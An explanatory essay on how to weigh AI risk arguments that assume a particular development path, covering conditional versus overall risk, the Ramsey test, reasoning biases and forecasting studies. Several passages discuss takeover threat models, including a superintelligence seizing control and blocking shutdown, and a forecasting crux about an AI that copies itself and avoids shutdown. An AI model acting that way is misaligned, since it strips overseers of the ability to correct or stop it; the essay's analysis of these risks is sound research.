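# AI risk arguments that assume a particular development path, and how to weigh them

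## What does it mean for an AI risk argument to assume a path?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe a danger, and most also describe, explicitly or implicitly, how the dangerous AI comes to exist. The danger may be misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or misuse, or the breakdown of a society that relies too heavily on its machines. A *development path* is the way the AI comes to exist. It consists of what kind of system the AI is, how its developers train it, how fast it improves and how many actors build it. An argument is *path-specific* if its conclusion follows only on a particular path, and its *path assumption* is the premise that AI takes that path. A *path-neutral* argument is one that its author intends to hold on any plausible path.

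Researchers disagree about which path AI development will take, so two readers can accept every later step of an argument and still differ greatly in how worried they are, because they expect different kinds of AI. Often nobody states the assumption that divides them. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is an exception. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people routinely do.) The plan lists five assumptions, including that the current way of building AI will continue, and that ability will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. It also describes what follows if these assumptions are wrong. If current methods stall, much of the plan's research loses its relevance, but the danger shrinks too. If a new paradigm replaces current methods, many of the plans no longer fit,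 and DeepMind's team would have to rethink its approach from the ground up.

### The main paths

The plan's own path is based on language models, which are AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to be useful. Developers keep scaling the models up and add reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results so that it becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. They also give the models tools and use them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Developers built today's leading systems this way.

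Brain-like AI is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn knowledge and skills from experience by the same principles as the human brain. Neuroscientists do not yet agree on what those principles are, and nobody has such a system to test, so arguments about this path have to rely on evidence from people and animals.

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Emulating a human brain is a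 long way off. Researchers have full wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but they cannot yet record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

On the last path, advanced AI consists of many systems rather than a single mind. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) treats it as a collection of services that perform tasks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into what they call patchwork AGI, general ability that arises in a group of agents although no member has it alone. In their small-scale example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. They point out that most safety methods were designed for one powerful system. There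 might also be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, so testing each agent separately could miss it.

These paths can overlap. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticizes it for leaving out foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had read the report, perhaps contrary to Drexler's intention, as describing a future in which developers train a separate model from scratch for every task. The agents in a patchwork may instead be copies of a single language model. That future fits two of the paths above, so anyone estimating how likely each path is must first decide where to count it.

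### Pace and number of actors

The same kind of system can develop along different paths. Language models could improve by small steps or through a discontinuity (a sudden, large jump in ability), and one company could be far ahead or a dozen could be equally advanced. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a patchwork might also gain skills slowly, or that the whole network might become far more capable at once when someone introduces a better coordinator.

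The development path affects what a catastrophe would look like. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The standard example is a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

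Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a story set in 2040. Fakes and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too distrusted and distracted to cooperate, so they lose control of events, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

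The decisive type starts with one superintelligence, spreads everywhere at once and accelerates out of control, while the accumulative type starts with many ordinary systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions and builds up slowly as harms feed on each other. For the decisive type, Kasirzadeh recommends central control on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and for the accumulative type, a network of monitors that share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

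The 2040 story is a thought experiment that helps readers understand the sequence but doesn't measure how probable it is. Its most doubtful step is the last, in which the collapse becomes irrecoverable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, it gives little reason to think the world could not recover from one.

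Kasirzadeh's terms "decisive" and "accumulative" classify types of catastrophe, not the pace of AI progress. AI could improve steadily for twenty years and still lead to an abrupt disaster, for example if many misaligned systems failed together during a war. An argument about a sudden catastrophe therefore need not assume a discontinuity in AI progress.

### General and specific arguments

Some arguments for taking AI seriously assume very little of this. In *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, Sam Clarke places arguments on a spectrum by how much detail they give about what AI development looks like and how exactly it threatens the future. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally.) Clarke gives an example from near each end, and both start from the premise that transformative AI, which would change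 the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could plausibly arrive this century.

The next steps in the highly specific argument are that, if transformative AI arrives, something like the scenario in Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* is plausible, and that most of the value of the long-term future is lost in that scenario. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a world that hands more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals are subtly or badly wrong. The highly general argument has only one more step, which is that if transformative AI arrives this century, influencing it is probably among the best chances anyone has to improve the long-term future.

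Many arguments fall in between. Clarke's example is Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, which argues that AI systems could take control but doesn't commit to one way they might do it. It is fairly general about the harm, but it assumes a path, because many of its steps would no longer hold if the field moved away from machine learning. Detail about the harm and detail about the path can vary separately, so an argument that is vague about the harm may still depend heavily on one kind of AI.

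Clarke used the distinction mainly to clear up a recurring confusion. Expert disagreement about which disaster scenarios are plausible weakens only the specific versions of the case for concern, but critics conclude from it that the whole case fails. Commenters on the post agreed that general arguments are more likely to be right but complained that they give little guidance. For example, "The climate is messed up, probably due to human activity" suggests no remedy, whereas a claim about greenhouse gases suggests several.

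One commenter imagined Alice persuading Bob, on general grounds, that AGI will matter enormously. Bob starts to worry about discrimination and military use. Alice then has him work on training AI from human feedback as a remedy for misalignment, though he hasn't yet heard any reason to worry about misalignment. Clarke conceded that anyone persuaded by a specific argument should work on the problem it identifies, but still thought it was better to start with a very general argument.

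### Finding a hidden path assumption

Path assumptions are hard to spot in short arguments. For example, someone might argue that nobody can write down exactly what people value, and that a superintelligent AI pursuing anything else will seize control, so nobody will be able to correct the first mistake. This argument doesn't mention a development path. Readers can check whether it depends on one by listing what must be true for the conclusion to follow, then supposing each item false in turn and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

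The argument is a short version of one of six that Richard Ngo set out in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). It leaves out Ngo's premise that once an AI exceeds human level, it will improve its own intelligence very quickly and then prevent anyone from modifying it or shutting it down. If AI instead takes many years to get from human level to far beyond it, it may still be true that nobody can specify human values and that a powerful enough system with other goals would seize control. But developers would meet weaker versions of the problem first, when mistakes are survivable, and would have time to correct them, so it would no longer follow that "the first mistake will be the last". The argument is path-specific because it depends on the missing premise about speed, which is a path assumption.

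A defender could still reach the pessimistic conclusion by adding another claim, for instance that competition will stop companies and states from slowing down to make the corrections. That may well be right, but it is a new argument with its own assumptions, and Ngo lists it separately.

Besides speed, we can vary the kind of AI the argument assumes. The short argument is about "a superintelligent AI", a single agent with goals. When a reader raised Drexler's picture of AI as services, Ngo answered that, if accurate, it would greatly weaken the argument above, somewhat weaken the one about competition, and barely affect those about misuse or the size of AI's impact.

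The same test can be applied to reassuring arguments. In its plan, Google DeepMind postpones work on certain risks, including superintelligence, because it expects evidence about them to arrive before the harm does. If we drop the assumption that progress is roughly continuous, a system might acquire a dangerous ability between evaluations, and the case for waiting fails too. The test doesn't show whether the assumption in either example is true, which requires a different kind of evidence.

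### Conditional and overall risk

"Risk" has several meanings in this literature. Kasirzadeh lists four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Here it means probability. Let D stand for a catastrophe that AI causes. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe supposing that AI takes a given path, written P(D|path), where the bar reads "given". Formally,

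P(D|path) = P(D and path) / P(path),

provided that P(path) is greater than zero. Of all the probability that the path has, this is the fraction in which catastrophe happens. *Overall risk*, written P(D), is the probability of catastrophe across all the paths, each weighted by how likely it is.

A good path-specific argument is evidence about P(D|path) for the path it assumes. It doesn't show how likely that path is, or how high the conditional risk is on other paths, which could be lower or higher. Someone who rejects the path assumption has a reason to give the argument less weight in estimating P(D), but would need a separate reason to think catastrophe is unlikely on the path they expect.

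### Three things called a path

The word "path" has other meanings in two neighbouring literatures, where it usually appears in the phrase *path dependence*. A process is path dependent if its end result depends on the order of earlier events.

In machine learning, the process is a single training run. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. If the sensitivity is high, two runs that differ only slightly can produce models that behave differently in new situations, and what a model learns early tends to persist. If it is low, similar runs produce models that behave in much the same way, and late changes in training can undo what the model learned earlier. Both cases could occur on the same development path, and even in the same laboratory.

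In economics, the process is the adoption of a technology or an institution, and the usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. As more typists learned the layout, it made more sense to sell machines and textbooks that used it, until it was locked in, meaning that people chose it because everyone else had. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous. His paper *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) defines a random process as path dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its history, and path independent if the effect of its history eventually disappears.

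*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) sets a stricter test, under which the order of events must matter, not just which events occurred. A standard model, the Pólya urn, shows the difference. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After two reds and a blue are drawn, the urn holds three red balls and two blue, so the chance that the next ball is red is 3/5, whatever order the three draws came in. Different urns settle at different proportions of red, which is enough for David's definition. But the urn fails Page's test because the odds depend only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn. The definition at the start of this passage follows Page in referring to order.

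An argument can be path-specific even if neither kind of path dependence exists, because it only requires that the danger differ between kinds of AI. When they do exist, the two kinds of path dependence affect different probabilities. Lock-in affects P(path). If early investment in language models has already shut out the alternatives, AI is more likely to follow that path. The order of events inside a training run affects P(D|path), because it can change which goals a model ends up with, given that AI has taken the language-model path.

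## Can someone who expects a different path judge the argument fairly?

A reader who expects language models to keep improving until they surpass people can still fairly judge an argument that brain-like AI would be dangerous. How likely AI is to take that path, P(path), and how dangerous the path would be, P(D|path), are separate judgements, and a low estimate of one puts no limit on the other. A doctor who doubts that a patient has a rare disease can still say how often the disease kills.

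Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asks for this kind of judgement from readers who reject the starting premise. His request is reasonable, but the reader's task is harder than the doctor's because the reader has to imagine the path instead of consulting records of earlier patients. Psychologists have found that imagining something distorts people's judgement of it.

### The Ramsey test

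The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the basic procedure, which philosophers call the Ramsey test, in a 1929 footnote. When two people argue over whether q will happen if p does, and neither is sure of p, Ramsey thought that they add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debate q on that basis. In the short version in *Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, a person should believe "if A then B" if adding A to their beliefs would lead them to believe B. Ramsey was also thinking of degrees of belief, for which the test yields a conditional probability, P(q|p).

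Ramsey's two people are unsure about p. Someone who firmly believes that p is false can't just add it, because it would contradict what they already believe. In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Robert Stalnaker proposed that such a person add p, change their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and then ask whether the conclusion holds.

The "if" of elementary logic gives a very different result from the Ramsey test. Suppose a reader thinks brain-like AI has a 5 percent chance of coming first, and that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance if it does. In elementary logic, "if brain-like AI comes first, there will be a catastrophe" is false only when brain-like AI comes first and no catastrophe follows. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the statement is 95.5 percent likely to be true. The reader would then seem to endorse the argument, despite thinking there is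 a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe would follow if brain-like AI came first. Under the Ramsey test, the statement's probability is 10 percent.

The test has known limits. The encyclopedia article *Ramsey test* mentions a series of "triviality" results, which show that the test leads to absurd consequences when combined with some natural-looking rules for changing one's mind. In the best known of the related proofs, David Lewis showed in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no statement has a probability that always equals P(B|A). These results matter for theories of what "if" means, but they don't undermine the conditional probability itself, which is all that a reader weighing a risk argument needs.

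### Applying the test to an argument

Here is a short argument about brain-like AI. Such an AI would learn what to want from a reward signal that its developers design. Nobody knows how to design a signal that would make the AI care about people, so it would end up with goals of its own. Once it was more capable than people, it would take control from them.

Our reader, who gives this path a 5 percent chance, begins by assuming only that the first AI to surpass people learns by the same principles as the brain. Some of the reader's other beliefs conflict with this assumption. For example, the reader may expect advanced AI to start out by imitating human writing and to do much of its reasoning in English, where developers can read it. Both expectations assume the language-model path, so the reader has to set aside any reassurance based on them.

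The reader keeps all their other beliefs, including those about competition between companies, how quickly governments react, and how well people defend power grids and banks. It is difficult to assume only the path and nothing more. Someone who pictures brain-like AI may also picture a single laboratory that discovers it in secret and has a superintelligence within a week. The person who made the argument may expect that too. But brain-like AI could also improve over ten years in a dozen laboratories, so the sudden version is an extra assumption, and adding it can only make the whole story less probable.

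The reader can now judge each step of the argument as if AI had developed along this path. Nobody may know how to design a suitable reward signal today, but that could change on this path. Developers who had worked out how the brain learns might also have found out why people care about one another, or they might have understood only the learning. The reader also has to judge whether an AI with goals of its own would take control. It would have to want something that people would otherwise stop it from getting, and be able to defeat their defences. If the reader puts the chance of takeover on this path at 30 percent, the argument is fairly strong but applies to an unlikely path. The 5 percent chance the reader gave the path itself should not have influenced the 30 percent.

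### The same path with different details

"Change as little as possible" is vague advice, and people follow it in different ways. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues met this problem in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* when they asked forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe would be if various events happened first. One of their examples is the US government passing a set of AI regulations. The rules might lower the risk, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make politicians act. A forecaster could consider only the effect of the rules, or also what their passage suggests about the state of AI. Most participants seem to have considered both.

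Judging an argument conditional on a development path includes considering what else would probably be true if AI developed that way. If brain-like AI comes first, progress with language models has probably stalled, perhaps for years. That matters to the argument because it affects how much computing power is available and how well prepared people are. Two readers who agree about everything else may still picture these conditions differently.

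People's general views about AI can also affect their answers, because they may imagine the same event differently. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who thinks it is safe may imagine an incident that only technically meets the wording of the question.

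One of their questions was about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. In a version that forecasters spent about ten minutes on, the median worried forecaster put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if the disasters happened and 23 percent if they didn't. In a more carefully worded version that they spent about an hour on, the figures were 17 percent and 23 percent, so the disasters now lowered the median estimate. Perhaps some forecasters pictured AI getting out of control and others pictured governments starting to take the risk seriously. With eleven people in the group, the reversal could also be chance.

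One remedy is to spell out more of the path in the condition. This reduces the misunderstandings, but the answer then applies to a narrower path.

### How imagination and belief distort judgement

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, each group thought the outcome it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. In a second experiment, reported with the first in 1978, people who imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team were more likely to expect an invitation to a major bowl game than people who imagined a bad one. Participants in both experiments received no new information about the candidates or the team.

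In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind and found the same effect when people explained an outcome rather than imagined it. Koehler proposed that to explain or imagine something, people temporarily treat it as true. They then interpret the evidence in light of it and stop looking for alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterward. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and the Ramsey test is such a task. A reader who conscientiously supposes that brain-like AI comes first may finish with a higher estimate of P(path) for no good reason.

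Imagining a scenario can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were concrete, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A single machine seizing power is easier to picture than the slow weakening of many institutions, so imagining both may make the first seem more likely to a reader and the second less likely.

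Disbelief causes a different error. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) gave people short logical arguments and told them to assume that the premises were true and accept only what followed from them. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The table shows how often people accepted each type of argument.

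| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

People accepted arguments with believable conclusions more often, by 33 percentage points when the conclusion followed and 61 points when it didn't. They were good at spotting a bad argument for something they disbelieved, but they accepted most bad arguments when they already agreed with the conclusion. If the same happens with arguments about AI risk, a sceptic will find the flaws in an alarming argument and miss similar flaws in a reassuring one, and a worried reader will do the reverse.

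These arguments were about cigarettes and vitamin tablets, which few people feel strongly about. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) chose a subject that people do feel strongly about, the death penalty. They gave 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it the same two invented studies, one showing that executions deter murder and one showing that they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. The quality of the methods couldn't explain this, because the researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half the students.

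Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the exercise in 1984 to find a way to correct the bias. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference. They succeeded by telling students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

When a reader expects a different path, imagining the path the argument assumes tends to raise their estimate, and disbelieving in that path tends to lower it. There is no reason to think these two errors cancel out.

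### What happened when forecasters supposed the same events

If two people disagree only about which path AI will take, they should agree once both suppose the same path. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing this in a study run in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg et al., 2024). The study brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

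The participants forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

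The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. For each one, the forecasters estimated the risk of catastrophe if the event happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. The table gives group medians for some of the more informative questions.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
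| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are on the way | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

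The event in the first row was one of the best for bringing the sides together. Finding out whether it had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. The change is larger when measured as a ratio, because the worried median is 25 times the sceptical one if evaluators do find such an AI and about 230 times if they don't. But the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance, so they didn't expect to be persuaded.

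Small expected changes in a sceptic's estimate are not in themselves a sign of a closed mind, because anyone's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise it to 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent already equals the full 0.1 percent.

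The remaining gap suggests that the two sides disagree about what would follow from an event as well as whether it will happen. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were quite close, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

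This only partly tests whether people can agree after supposing a path, because the forecasters supposed one event at a time and a path combines many. The researchers also chose participants for their disagreement.

The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes more theory than pointing to history. Another agreed that this probably explained the difference, but still thought it a very bad sign for a complicated argument if it failed to shift the views of people with good forecasting records.

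Forecasters' records give the sceptics only limited support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, which covered AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate overall. On AI, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve, but it gives little evidence about whether fast improvement leads to catastrophe.

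### Separating the path from its consequences

The institute has since worked with economists to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately, though for economic growth rather than catastrophe. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked economists how likely each scenario was and what would happen to the US economy in each. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks.

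The researchers then split the total variance (a measure of spread) in the forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3 percent of it, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16.1 percent. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. So these economists would still disagree about growth even if they knew how fast AI would improve.

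This contrast may be somewhat overstated. Karger and colleagues concede that economists who assumed the rapid scenario could have pictured different machines, because it combined intellectual abilities with robotics. They judge from the written explanations that the effect was small, because economists who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. The calculation also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which of the two will happen. But the median growth forecasts for those scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so merging them probably can't explain most of the result.

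The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, their median estimate for such a catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47 percent. Each model's forecast rose, typically by a factor of 1.42, under the assumption that AI abilities would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted.

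AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional questions first on its list of open problems. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because nobody can score them if the condition isn't met. This will apply to most forecasts about paths that AI doesn't take.

### Where public arguments part ways

People who argue about AI in public rarely give probabilities, so Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at their reasons instead. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into premises and conclusions. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. In each pair, they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers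 settled all the others.

Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 percent of the roots of disagreement, and forecasts made up 25.7 percent. Both shares were well above what you would expect from how often speakers made such claims. Disagreements about present facts made up 19 percent, about half the expected share, and disagreements about values made up 11.1 percent. The speakers mostly agreed on what AI can do now and that extinction would be bad.

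The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI can't be controlled in the long run. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to disasters that allow no second chance. If the two men settled the question of gradual improvement, which is a path assumption, four more of their disagreements would disappear. Their disagreement about recovery would remain, because it concerns what happens on the path.

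The distinction between forecasts and causal claims doesn't always match the distinction between claims about the path and claims about its consequences. For example, LeCun's argument that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead is causal, but it supports a view about how many actors will build advanced AI. The speakers also weren't answering one another, and might have conceded some points if they had been. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the summaries are probably sound, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. The study's most useful warning is that 76 percent of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

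### A test for fairness

These findings suggest a short procedure for anyone judging an argument about a path they don't expect:

1. Write down the path assumption in one sentence, and remove any detail that the argument doesn't need.
2. Give separate estimates of how likely the path is and how likely the conclusion is on that path.
3. Invent a story, as detailed as the argument's own, in which AI takes the path and the conclusion turns out false.
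4. Imagine that the same evidence and the same number of steps led to the opposite conclusion, and ask whether the argument would seem as strong.

A sceptic may reject the argument about brain-like AI because nobody has observed such a system, but accept LeCun's prediction that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI the way a filter blocks spam. That prediction concerns assistants at least as capable as the attacking AI, which nobody had observed when LeCun made it. Applying the fourth step reveals this double standard. A worried reader who expects a sudden jump in ability also has to consider LeCun's argument on its own terms, by supposing that progress is gradual and widely shared and asking whether safety would follow. The third step might produce a story in which millions of assistants share one flaw and fail together. That story would count against LeCun's conclusion even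 if LeCun were right about the path, which the objection that progress won't be gradual does not do.

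## How much should an argument about one path change an overall estimate of risk?

An argument about one path should change the overall risk estimate by the amount it changes the estimated risk on that path, multiplied by the path's probability. If it raises the estimated risk on a path by 30 percentage points, and that path has a 25 percent chance, the overall estimate goes up by 7.5 points. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a list of the possible paths.

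### Adding up the paths

Suppose that a list of three paths, A, B and C, has no overlaps and leaves nothing out, so that AI will take exactly one of them. Any catastrophe D must then happen on one of the three. Since the three cases can't occur together, their probabilities add up:

P(D) = P(D and A) + P(D and B) + P(D and C).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(D and A) equals P(A) × P(D|A), and the same goes for B and C. Therefore

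P(D) = P(A) × P(D|A) + P(B) × P(D|B) + P(C) × P(D|C).

By the law of total probability, overall risk for any number of paths is the average of the risk on each path, weighted by how likely that path is. It therefore can't be higher than the risk on the most dangerous path or lower than the risk on the safest.

The sum counts some catastrophes twice if paths overlap and misses some if the list of paths is incomplete. One way to avoid overlaps is to define each path by the kind of AI that first surpasses people. Each path's conditional risk then has to cover everything that happens afterwards, including any danger from other kinds of AI that people build later.

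Here is an example with invented numbers. "Anything else" includes the possibility that no AI ever surpasses people.

| Path | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to overall risk | Share of overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 60% | 10% | 6 points | 28% |
| Brain-like AI | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points | 58% |
| Anything else | 15% | 20% | 3 points | 14% |
| Total | 100% | | 21.5% | 100% |

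Brain-like AI accounts for 58 percent of the risk, although it is less than half as likely as language-model agents.

### What a single argument can change

Suppose the reader who holds these views used to think that brain-like AI carried a risk of only 20 percent. Their overall estimate was then 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 percent. They raised the 20 percent to 50 because of an argument that brain-like AI would be hard to align, which added 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points and brought the overall estimate to 21.5 percent.

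Now suppose that progress in language models convinces the reader that brain-like AI has only a 10 percent chance of coming first, and the reader gives the other 15 points to language-model agents. The overall risk becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.15 × 20% = 15.5%.

The reader finds the argument about brain-like AI as convincing as before, but it now adds only 3 points to overall risk instead of 7.5. The drop in overall risk also depends on which path gains the probability. If the 15 points of probability had gone to "anything else", overall risk would have fallen only to 17 percent.

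The same limits apply to reassuring arguments. In the original example, even a proof that language-model agents are safe would lower the overall estimate by only 6 points, which is all their path contributes. Someone who expects advanced AI to come from language models, and thinks they are harmless, can still have good reason to worry about the other paths.

The calculation so far assumes that the argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming its main argument is correct. The reader can account for possible flaws by using the law of total probability again, this time to combine the cases where the argument is sound and where it is flawed. If the reader thinks the argument about brain-like AI is 70 percent likely to be sound, and would return to an estimate of 20 percent if it were flawed, the conditional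 risk should be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41 percent. The argument then raises the overall estimate by about 5 percentage points.

This correction matters most when an argument concludes that the risk is tiny. Suppose someone argues that language-model agents carry a risk of 0.1 percent. A reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is still 10 percent if it is. The conditional risk is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times the argued figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* discusses the same problem in safety reports on particle physics experiments.

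### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to read a conditional risk as an overall risk. A reader might take "Brain-like AI would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe" to mean "AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe", when the overall figure in the example is 21.5 percent.

This mistake is easy to make with published estimates because they measure different things. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the survey with other published figures and warned that most of them aren't directly comparable. For example, Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises, covers only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070. It is like one entry in the table's "contribution" column, rather than a conditional or overall risk, and other types of catastrophe would add to the total.

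Readers can also mistake the probability of a scenario given catastrophe, P(scenario|D), for the probability of catastrophe given that scenario, P(D|scenario). For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 of the 135 researchers contacted responded. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100 percent among the possible scenarios. Their answers estimate P(scenario|D), and would look the same whether they thought catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible. In the three-path example, P(brain-like AI|D) is 58 percent and P(D|brain-like AI) is 50 percent. These are close, but after the reader cuts the probability of brain-like AI to 10 percent, the first falls to 32 percent and the second stays at 50.

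Another error is to dismiss an argument because AI probably won't take the path it assumes. A reader who ignored every path with less than a 50 percent chance would consider only language-model agents and miss nearly three-quarters of the risk in the table. A path does become negligible when its probability is low enough. A path with a 1 percent chance can add at most 1 percentage point to the overall estimate, however frightening the argument about it. Whether 1 point is negligible depends on what is at stake and what acting would require.

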